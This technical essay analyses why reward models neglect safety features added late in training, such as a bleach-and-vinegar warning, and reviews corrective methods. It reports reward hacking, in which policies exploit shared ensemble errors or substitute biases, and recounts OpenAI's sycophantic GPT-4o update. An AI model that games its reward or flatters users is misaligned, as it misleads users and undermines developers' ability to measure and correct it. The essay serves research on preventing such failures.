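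Safety conflict pairs are also hard to obtain and to label correctly. A policy that tends to do everything well or nothing well will seldom produce a short answer with the right warning and a thorough answer without it, so developers may have to write both. Labellers who don't know that bleach and vinegar react will then choose the thorough answer. In the linear model, if labellers choose the answer with the warning in a fraction p of conflict pairs, the warning's lead tends to log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 at 70% and zero at 50%. At 40%, the conflict pairs would teach the reward model to favour the dangerous answer.

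### Reweighting, repetition and old data

Developers who already have a few conflict pairs can weight them more heavily in the loss or repeat them, which are equivalent in the linear model. Counting each conflict pair ten times raises their share from 1% to about 9%, which gives nearly the same weights as the bottom row of the first table. This takes almost no effort, and I expect most teams to try it first.

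However, neither option adds information. Suppose 1,000 pairs include ten conflict pairs, and labellers chose the warning in seven of them. The estimated lead of the warning is log(7/3), or 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69. Counting each pair ten times does not change that uncertainty, while 100 different conflict pairs would reduce it to 0.22. Reweighting is impossible if the data contain no conflict pairs.

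A large network may also memorise repeated pairs without changing how it scores new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models seem to have done this with exceptions to their preference for length. More selective reweighting may work better. Moya and colleagues cite *Patterning in practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), which estimates how preference pairs affect a reward model's behaviour and reweights them to change that behaviour in a chosen direction.

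Mixing old pairs with new ones protects what the reward model learned before, but in the linear example it doesn't help the late feature. Suppose training continues from a weight of 4 on thoroughness, with one first-round pair for every second-round pair and no conflict pairs. After 58 units on each kind, the weights are 5.0 on thoroughness and 0.5 on identifying the danger. Without the old pairs, they were 4.6 and 0.6. Training from zero on the same mixture gives 4.3 and 1.4, so the improvement comes from discarding the old weights.

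In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues added ties to the original pairs and trained on the mixture, starting either from the original language model or from the model already trained on the original pairs. The table gives Llama's accuracy on pairs with the spurious pattern reversed, when the added ties were those with the largest margins.

| Task and number of ties | Fresh start | Continued training |
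|---|---|---|
| Hotels, 100 ties | 55.9% | 67.3% |
| Hotels, 2,000 ties | 95.3% | 80.2% |
| Emojis, 100 ties | 50.3% | 61.3% |
| Emojis, 2,000 ties | 75.5% | 66.8% |

Continued training worked better than a fresh start with few ties and worse with many. The gap between the two methods was larger in the scores themselves. Before the researchers added any ties, the scores of two equally good hotels typically differed by about 5.2. After training with 2,000 ties, the typical difference was 0.7 with a fresh start and 5.7 with continued training. The continued model had become more accurate but no less sensitive to the irrelevant details, perhaps because a second pass over the original pairs had enlarged all its margins.

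In the linear model and a small neural network, the starting point made almost no difference. This fits the earlier derivations, because the researchers trained both close to the lowest point of the loss, but trained the language models for only one pass over the mixture. The data added later consisted of ties meant to correct reliance on an old feature, so the experiment doesn't test whether a new safety feature gains weight. It does show that a language model can still rely on the old feature after corrective data is added.

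Kim and colleagues found something similar in a reward model. When they continued training on 412,000 new pairs, using a small add-on and leaving the final scoring layer frozen, accuracy on the short-answer test went from 24.9% to 24.8%. It rose to 49.3% only when they retrained all the weights.

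## Changing how the reward is built

The AI company DeepSeek used two reward models for general requests when it trained its R1 model. Its 2025 paper describes a helpfulness model trained on preference pairs and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers individually labelled safe or unsafe. Because the safety model has its own loss, its error doesn't depend on what the helpfulness model has learned. In the bleach example, a separate safety model would begin the second round with an error of 0.5 instead of 0.018.

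But separation only removes the old feature's head start. Suppose developers train a new model from scratch on the second-round pairs and add its score to the old model's. This has the same effect as resetting the margins between two stages of DPO training. A warning now adds 2.4 to the score instead of 0.6, but the thorough answer that never mentions the gas still scores 4 points higher than the short warning.

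To close that gap, the developers also have to change the question they ask labellers. A labeller who judges only safety will mark thorough instructions for mixing bleach and vinegar as unsafe and a two-sentence warning as safe. These labels serve the same purpose as conflict pairs if the sample contains both kinds of answer.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) offers some evidence that safety-only labels help. Lin and Brown used six simulated robot tasks whose rewards ignored safety, with preferences generated by a program. When the preferences reflected only safety, they learned a reward from them and added it to the task reward. The resulting agents committed about 1% as many safety violations as agents trained on the task reward alone, and performed as well as agents trained with the true safety signal. When the preferences mixed safety with various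 users' goals, an equally weighted sum of the learned and task rewards led to 5% as many violations as the task reward alone, and task performance fell to 82% of that achieved with the true safety signal.

DeepSeek puts each general prompt in either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only that set's reward model scores the answer. The two scores are never added together, so a high score from one model can't offset a low score from the other. But a prompt put in the wrong set is scored by the wrong model. A question about mouldy tiles looks like an ordinary household request, and if it is put in the helpfulness set, the safety model never scores the answer.

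### Rules and gates

Developers can also write the safety feature as a rule. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They broke the desired behaviour into short statements that a language model can check, such as whether an answer apologises or sounds judgemental. They added a weighted sum of the results to the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness. The policy trained on this combined reward scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

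Blocking could still occur when developers fit the weights on the rules. Mu and colleagues choose weights so that the better answer's total score is at least 1 higher than the worse answer's, and a pair that already meets this target has no further effect on the weights. In the bleach example, the old model already scores the better answer 4 higher in every second-round pair, so a rule about dangers would get no weight. The method can avoid this because it has a language model write specific kinds of training answers, including polished ones that break a rule.

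A gate goes further and removes the trade-off. Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, describes a simulated emergency department where language models treat patients by calling software tools. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, and some of them are safety-critical. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any safety-critical criterion fails}\\ \text{share of all criteria met} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

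A model that meets ten of eleven criteria gets no reward if the one it misses is safety-critical.

The gate works here because zero is the lowest possible reward. Developers can't apply it directly to a Bradley–Terry score, which has no natural zero. If a clumsy but safe answer scores −3, setting a dangerous answer's score to 0 would rank it above the safe one.

A gate can also leave the model with little to learn from. On tasks with many steps, the models Dent tested typically met between 40% and 60% of the criteria but almost always failed a safety-critical one. If every attempt scores zero, the reward doesn't distinguish attempts that nearly passed from those that failed badly.

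The gate is also only as reliable as the judge that checks the criteria. Dent compared a language model's verdicts on 44 criteria with the simulator's own log. In 46 of the 63 disagreements, the language model had passed an action that did not appear in the log.

Dent doesn't claim that the reward is ready for training, and reports no training run. One reason is that models met 92.9% of the criteria in a test of ten tasks where the right course is to hold back. Dent argues that rewarding such criteria would mostly reinforce models for avoiding particular mistakes they have already learned to avoid, instead of teaching clinical judgement.

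### How competition returns through the weights

When developers add two scores, they must choose how much each one counts. Suppose a helpfulness model gives a thorough answer 4 and a short warning 0, while a safety model gives them 0 and 1. With a weight of w on the safety score, the thorough answer leads by 4 − w. If the drift penalty β is 1, training with a weight of 1 multiplies the odds of the thorough answer against the warning by about 20, even though the safety model correctly scores the warning higher. A weight of 6 multiplies them by 0.14.

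Even when both scores are put on a common scale, the effective weight on safety can change during training as the policy becomes safer. For example, developers might divide each score by its standard deviation across all answers. An unsafe answer then loses 2 points if half of the answers are unsafe, but about 10 if only 1% are.

Lin and Brown measured this sensitivity. In some runs, one user goal had ten times as much preference data as the others. With a weight of 0.1 on the learned reward, agents did well at their tasks but committed many safety violations. With a weight of 0.9, they acted safely but did well only on tasks that matched the majority's goal.

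Their alternative learns a set of behaviours from the preferences, then trains a second policy to choose among them using the task reward alone, so the two rewards don't need to be weighted. Violations fell to 2% or 3% of the level without any safety signal, while the method kept about 92% of the standard task performance. In a toy language test with one query and three types of response, it eliminated harmful choices, but the task reward was 0.75 instead of 0.95. The method's limitation is that the second policy can only do what the learned behaviours allow.

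OpenAI ran into the weighting problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which became noticeably more flattering. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its post-mortem, explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

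This is the reverse of neglect, because the signal added later overpowered an older one. That can happen even if the older signal doesn't change. If it takes 1 point off a flattering answer and users' ratings add 1.5, the policy gains half a point by flattering. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or an experiment that isolated the new signal, so its explanation is a considered judgement rather than a measurement.

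The usual checks didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations and tests with small groups of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process and launched the model.

### Giving more weight to preferences about safety

Another approach keeps one reward model and changes its training target. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare short clips of a simulated racing car and to say whether each clip was safe. If only one clip was safe, it received a preference label of 1. If both were safe and the person preferred one for another reason, such as speed, the preferred clip received a label of 0.75.

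The paper's theorem states that reward models trained this way prioritize safety over other objectives. The proof compares the errors used to update the model's weights. When the model gives each clip an even chance of being preferred, the error is 0.5 on a safety preference and 0.25 on any other, so a safety preference has twice the effect on the weights.

That argument holds only "around uncertain predictions", a limit stated in the proof, but predictions are already confident by the time a late feature is added. At a margin of 4, the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.98. The error on a safety pair is then 0.02, while a pair with a label of 0.75 has an error of 0.23 in the opposite direction. The proof also does not account for correlated features or the number of pairs of each kind. It gives a reason to expect safer behaviour under some conditions, which is a much weaker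 result than the stated theorem.

The method could still help a late feature by keeping the old feature from building up a large lead. With a label of 0.75, training stops increasing the margin once it reaches log 3, or 1.10. The table applies this to the bleach example, where each round trains for 58 units on each kind of pair it includes.

| Labels on the thoroughness pairs | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on identifying the danger | Lead of the thorough answer in a conflict pair |
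|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the first round, then danger pairs only | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 in the first round, then danger pairs only | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 in the first round, then 0.75 alongside the danger pairs | 1.2 | 2.5 | −1.3 |

In the bottom row, the developers discover the problem late and replay the old pairs with weaker labels. Training on those pairs lowers the old weight, which leaves more error on the danger pairs, and the short warning overtakes the thorough answer after about 28 units. With ordinary labels, replaying the old pairs gave weights of 5.0 and 0.5. But if the developers use this method on the new pairs and don't replay the old ones, nothing changes, because a safety label of 1 is the same as an ordinary label.

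The racing experiments show that the labels can change behaviour. After 500 comparisons, cars trained with safety labels spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on ordinary preferences. They also slowed down on bends and covered less of the track than cars trained on preferences that allowed "equally good" as an answer. Asking people about safety added only about half a second per comparison. When Kazantzidis and colleagues varied the labels, raising the safety label reduced driving on the grass, whatever the value of the label for other reasons.

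When the track had potholes and other cars, lowering the label for ordinary preferences to 0.75 led to fewer collisions with cars but more driving on grass and over potholes. The method depends on accurate safety judgements. Random errors in 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips did little harm, but the method failed once errors reached 15% of the comparisons that involved an unsafe clip. None of these tests involved a language model or a hazard introduced after the first round of training.

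### Penalising dependence on a feature

Invariance methods add a loss term meant to reduce the reward model's reliance on spurious features. The methods differ in what this term penalises.

Wang and colleagues, whose dataset with the planted phrase appeared earlier, penalise differences between groups of answers. For length, they sort the answers into bins from short to long and compare how the scores are distributed in each bin. The loss becomes

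$$-\log \sigma(m) + \lambda \sum_{b,b'} \text{MMD}(P_b, P_{b'})$$

where P_b is the distribution of scores in bin b and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. A reward model that ignores length should give similar distributions in every bin, as long as length has no connection with quality. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that similar distributions are necessary for such a model but don't guarantee it.

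The penalty could weaken a safety feature added later. In the second round of the bleach example, every thorough answer identifies the danger and no cursory one does. If the developers name thoroughness as the feature to ignore, the distributions match only when w₁ + w₂ = 0. The penalty therefore pushes down the credit for warnings as strongly as it pushes down the credit for thoroughness. Wang and colleagues also test a version that compares bins separately among preferred and rejected answers. That version would have no effect here, since every preferred answer is thorough and every rejected one is cursory.

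*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature. It splits the reward model's internal state into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. A second scoring layer is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and the network is penalised whenever the prediction succeeds. Another penalty limits how much information the causal part carries, and a third applies when the two parts together fail to preserve the original state.

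Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM reduced sensitivity to length and flattery. But the preference labels don't mark which features are causal. If length predicts the preference, the first penalty pushes length out of the non-causal part and towards the part that sets the score. The limit on information could also remove a redundant safety feature. Once thoroughness predicts every choice, knowing whether a response identifies a danger adds nothing to the prediction, so the limit favours dropping that feature.

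PRISM, a method by Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), targets several shortcuts at once, such as length and tone. It penalises reliance on them, using a measure of similarity between answers that is designed to ignore them. Like the method of Wang and colleagues, it requires someone to decide which features are shortcuts. This is easy for emojis but hard for thoroughness, because thoroughness is a real reason to prefer an answer.

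### Removing a direction from the internal state

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training, without changing its weights. To find the direction for length, they average the model's final internal state over padded correct answers and over concise ones, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. They then remove that direction from the internal state h of every new answer:

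$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the score can no longer depend on where the answer lies along p.

The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers, length-adjusted win rates improved for four of the five reward models, and average accuracy on school maths problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

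The right correction strength (α) varied between models. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence from one Skywork model, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to almost zero at α = 1.5. In another Skywork model, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. Stated confidence can carry information about correctness, and the correction removes that information too.

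A safety feature added late could lose credit in the same way. In the earlier example where the directions for thoroughness and danger overlapped, a bare warning scored 1.2 before any training on danger. Removing the thoroughness direction would take away all of that 1.2, and only more training could give the warning new credit.

### When one bias replaces another

Even if a correction stops the reward from favouring long answers, training will still push the policy towards whatever else raises its score. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when the correction shifts this pressure to another spurious feature without improving true quality. They classify a correction's outcome by comparing a policy trained before the correction with one trained after it.

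| Change in true quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a further category for corrections whose outcome changes with the audit data used to design them.

Developers normally check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the set includes each answer's true quality. In their proof, they keep the reward, the correction and the audit data the same and change only the model from which policy training starts, so every audit score stays the same but the outcomes differ.

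A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training with a drift penalty then shifts the average of feature j by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \text{cov}(j,i)\, w_i$$

where cov(j, i) says how features j and i vary together in the starting model's answers. If a correction removes a weight of 1 on length and β is 1, the average of every other feature changes by minus its covariance with length. The table takes accuracy as the measure of true quality.

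| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The two covariances describe the starting model, so a fixed set of other models' answers needn't reveal them.

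Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can distinguish these outcomes by examining answers from the policies trained before and after the correction. This still requires a measure of true quality and a list of the spurious features that might change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery.

Their main experiment, mentioned briefly at the start, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran four random seeds at each of three values of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 8 had these effects:

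| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the penalty a success. Comparison with the runs without a penalty is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

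It is less clear that the policy became less accurate because the reward favored confidence. Shorter answers leave less room for reasoning and qualifications, so the penalty could have directly reduced accuracy and raised confidence. Either way, the result counts as harmful substitution under the taxonomy, which classifies results rather than causes. The cause matters to developers because rewarding expressions of doubt might fix a problem created by the reward for confidence, but not one created by shorter answers.

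Flattery didn't change significantly in that experiment, but a penalty on length could favour it in some models. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

They also retested published corrections. A calibration method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models ended up favouring short answers, three of them by more than their original length bias. Policy training compares answers to the same prompt, so the lower correlation across prompts was misleading.

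Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the retests. Another twelve tested the resulting policy and reported an improvement, but didn't report enough about other spurious features to rule out contaminated success or harmful substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure changes in the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. For most of these corrections, the published evidence is therefore too limited to show whether they succeeded or failed.

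### Where the freed credit goes

Suppose developers remove thoroughness from the reward model in the bleach example and train again on the second-round pairs. If identifying a danger is the only remaining feature that predicts the choice, its weight reaches 4.0 after 58 units. If the preferred answers also always have headings, and headings move the internal state as far as identifying a danger does, each feature gets a weight of 2.4. If headings move it three times as far, identifying a danger gets about 0.6, the same weight it had before the developers removed thoroughness.

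Even with no stand-in, removing the old feature can produce fewer warnings. Suppose the weights are 4.6 on thoroughness and 0.6 on identifying a danger, and β is 10. Suppose also that both features are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The covariance is positive because an answer that does one thing well tends to do the other well too. Training then raises the average for identifying dangers by (0.5 × 4.6 + 0.6)/10, or 0.29 standard deviations. If thoroughness earns no reward, the average rises by only 0.06.

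Most of the improvement in warnings had come from rewarding thoroughness. If more detailed answers tend to contain fewer warnings (a covariance of −0.5), the original reward lowers the average for warnings by 0.17, while the reward without thoroughness raises it by 0.06. The same edit to the reward model can therefore make a chatbot safer or more dangerous, depending on how detail and warnings are correlated in its answers.

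## Noticing that a feature is missing and keeping uncertainty about credit

After the first round of labelling in the bleach example, the weight on identifying a danger is 0 because no answer identified one. The weight would also be 0 if the developers had tested hundreds of warnings and found that labellers didn't care about them. A reward model that stores a single number for each weight can't distinguish these cases, but a learner that stores a distribution over weights can, because it also records how far each weight might be from the best estimate.

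### Blocking as correct inference

The Kalman filter is a standard method for updating such a distribution. Dayan and Kakade, in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, used it to model animal learning. It assumes that the reward r is a weighted sum of the features present, x, plus random noise with variance τ². The learner keeps a best estimate ŵ of the weights and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each weight and records how errors in different weights go together. Leaving out a term for weights that drift over time, each observation changes them as follows:

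$$\hat w \leftarrow \hat w + \frac{\Sigma x}{x^\top \Sigma x + \tau^2}\,(r - \hat w \cdot x), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - \frac{\Sigma x x^\top \Sigma}{x^\top \Sigma x + \tau^2}$$

The term in brackets is the same shared error as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The difference is the factor Σx, which can change the weight of a feature that isn't present.

Suppose both weights start at 0 with a variance of 1 and no covariance, and there is no noise. The table shows two orders of training in which every reward is 1.

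| Observation | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Variance of weight 1 | Variance of weight 2 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Then feature 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | | | | |
| Feature 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Then both features | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first order, the negative covariance means that the weights are known to add up to 1 but their split is unknown. When feature 1 alone then earns the full reward, its weight rises to 1 and the weight of the absent feature 2 falls to 0. Psychologists call this backward blocking. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce it and would leave feature 2's weight at 0.5. Dayan and Kakade note that backward blocking is robust in experiments on people but doesn't appear in every animal procedure.

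The second order is Kamin's procedure. Feature 2 has a weight of 0 before and after the joint observation, but its variance falls from 1 to 0. The observation shows that feature 2 adds nothing, because the reward would otherwise have differed from 1. If the joint reward had been 1.5, its weight would have moved straight to 0.5. Neglecting the new feature is therefore correct inference when rewards add up and are measured on an unbounded scale.

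It also requires the true weights to stay the same, which is doubtful when developers have just changed what they care about. If the learner allows for change by adding 0.5 to the variance of each weight between rounds, the estimated weight on feature 2 still ends at 0, but with a standard deviation of 0.61 and a negative covariance with the weight on feature 1. Feature 1 might now matter less and feature 2 correspondingly more.

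### What preference labels leave uncertain

The assumption of an open-ended scale fails for preference labels. Scores still add up in the Bradley–Terry model, but unanimous labels are already at their maximum.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, gives the corresponding formula for preference pairs. It fits a normal distribution around the most probable weights, with the inverse covariance matrix

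$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \sigma'(m)\, d\,d^\top$$

Here d lists the feature differences in a pair, λ is the inverse variance before training, and σ′(m) is the slope of the logistic function at the pair's margin. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so a pair that the reward model already predicts confidently reduces the uncertainty by about a fourteenth as much as a pair it can't predict.

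In the bleach example, suppose each weight starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each round has 222 unanimous pairs. The table compares this with labellers who rate the difference between the answers. Their ratings average 4 in both rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Data | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on identifying the danger |
|---|---|---|
| First round, preference labels | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 0 ± 1.0 |
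| Both rounds, preference labels | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Both rounds, ratings | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

The ratings show that warnings add nothing. The preference labels make a negative weight less likely but leave most of the original uncertainty.

Developers could use this uncertainty to choose which pairs to collect. A rough measure of how informative a pair would be is the slope times the variance of the margin. By this measure, a pair that differs only in the warning would be about 40 times as informative as another second-round pair, and a conflict pair would be about 15 times as informative. The measure depends on the learner's predictions, and the learner predicts that the thorough answer will win the conflict pair. If labellers chose the warning instead, that pair would change the weights far more.

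A common shortcut discards this information by leaving out the slopes, because updating them each time the model changes takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* uses this shortcut to keep its comparison practical. In the bleach example, the shortcut would make the uncertainty about danger fall to 0.1, as if the labels were ratings. Multiplying every uncertainty by a constant wouldn't fix this, because the uncertainty about features that never varied would grow by the same factor.

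### Treating a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to rewards that a person writes by hand. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward that works on her test maps of grass and dirt. The robot later reaches lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and drives through it because that is the shortest route.

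Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes she is likely to write a reward w̃ if it leads to good behaviour on the training maps, as judged by her true reward w*:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\right)$$

Here φ(ξ) counts the features along a path ξ the robot would take on the training maps if it followed w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule gives a distribution over w*. The training maps contain no lava, so a reward that penalises lava fits the designer's choice as well as one that gives lava zero weight, and the weight on lava stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

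The robot then samples many possible rewards from the distribution. It scores each place on a path by the lowest value any sampled reward gives it, and chooses the path with the highest total score. Some samples heavily penalise lava, so the robot goes around it.

In simulated grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test maps, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The same was true in a harder version, where the robot had 50 numerical readings for each place instead of a lava feature. All methods did much worse when the designer attached rewards to the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could only label lava as grass, dirt or target.

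In another test, which involved correlated features, two sensors agreed about the terrain throughout training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. A reward model trained only on second-round pairs would be in a similar position. If the possible weights ranged from (4, 0) to (0, 4), the worst-case score would be 0 for a thorough answer without a warning, 0 for a short warning and 4 for a thorough answer with the warning.

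But caution could also suppress warnings. After the first round, the weight on thoroughness is well established at 4, while the weight on identifying a danger might be anywhere from −1 to 1. Adding a warning to a thorough answer lowers its worst-case score from 4 to 3, so a cautious policy would leave the warning out. If the feature were "leaves a danger unmentioned", the same policy would include the warning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and expect that asking the designer further questions will be key.

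### Asking for the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe a robot that asks for help when its features can't explain what a person does. The robot carries a cup of coffee across a table, and a person pushes its arm away from a laptop. The method, FERL, then has four steps:

1. The robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. It models people as choosing a path with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the path's reward, and estimates β. A low β means the push looks nearly random under the rewards it considers.
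2. If β is below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". The person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak.
3. A small neural network learns the feature from pairs of points along each trace, using the Bradley–Terry model. The earlier point should have the higher value, so a trace with 39 points gives 741 comparisons.
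4. The robot adds the feature with a weight of 0 and returns to the original push to update the reward. It changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, which after step 3 is the new one.

Step 4 is almost the opposite of blocking, because the new feature gets all the credit for the correction.

With ten traces, the robot learned good approximations of most of the six features, though a feature about passing between two objects was harder to learn. In three tasks with one feature missing, FERL learned a more accurate reward than a method that learned from demonstrations of the whole task. Twelve people then taught features in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than the experts', but still led to better rewards than those the comparison method learned from expert demonstrations.

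These participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study also didn't evaluate step 1, which came from earlier work. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a competing method outperformed FERL when features were missing, although FERL received ten traces for each missing feature.

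Step 1 is the weak point for a redundant feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a single correction changes many features. Suppose the robot already has a feature for height above the table, and the push moves the cup down as well as away from the laptop. The robot can explain the push as a preference for staying low. It then increases the weight on height, never asks for a trace, and may later carry the cup low over the laptop.

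The same thing would happen in the bleach example. The old reward model gives the labellers' second-round choices a probability of 98%, so no feature seems to be missing. The small error that slows learning about danger also keeps the test from detecting the missing feature.

A few conflict pairs, where labellers contradict the reward model, wouldn't necessarily reveal a missing feature. One test for preference pairs multiplies every margin by β and finds the value that best fits the labels. At β = 1, the margins are the right size. If all the margins are 4 or −4 and 1% of pairs are conflict pairs, the best β is log(99)/4, or 1.15. Margins of this size imply a 1.8% error rate, so the reward model's features seem to explain the labels better than expected. At 5% conflict pairs, β falls to 0.74, which means the margins are too large. Reading the conflict pairs would be more useful than counting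 them, since all of them would involve dangerous requests.

Developers can avoid having to detect a missing feature if they already know which features matter. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends FERL so that a person can teach each feature separately before teaching how to combine them, but somebody still has to think of the danger feature.

### What ensembles can measure

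A large reward model has too many weights for a full covariance matrix, so developers often train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Whether this works for a feature added later depends on the weights the models start from.

Suppose three members finish the first round with a weight of 4 on thoroughness and keep their random starting weights of −1, 0 and 1 on identifying a danger. After 58 units of second-round training, the weights on danger are about −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. The members' scores still differ on conflict pairs, where the thorough answer leads by 5, 4 and 3. If all three had started at 0, each would give the thorough answer a lead of 4, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty. One method in *RewardUQ* therefore penalises each member for moving away from its random starting weights.

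Many ensembles also share most of their network. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. If the shared network doesn't represent a danger, the ten small final layers can't show that it is missing.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested how much an ensemble of reward models gains from more varied members. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. They then used reward models to choose the best of several summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one. The rate was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles built from one language model and 90% for ensembles built from five.

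Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. In a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average score, which should penalise uncertain answers, generally worked no better than using the average alone. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved far from the training data, to answers where all the members made the same mistake.

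Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal such an error. If every member scores an answer 2 points too high, the scores are identical to those of accurate members judging an answer that really is 2 points better. Adding members doesn't help much when their errors are correlated. The number of independent members that J correlated ones are worth is

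$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.8, five members are worth 1.19 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.25. Detecting the shared part requires an outside measure of quality, such as a chemist's judgement of the cleaning advice.

Other recent results give little reason to rely on ensembles alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged a policy's solutions to school maths problems. With extended training, the combined reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two alternatives and found that no method was consistently best. It attributed the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence, but didn't test whether the methods improved a policy.

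Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how shared training reduces disagreement between models. Small language models that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent ones. Training only small add-ons after a late separation reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. These models predicted text rather than preferences, but reward models built from one language model also share most of their training. They also estimate that disagreement captures a larger share of a language model's uncertainty as models grow, so ensembles could become more useful.

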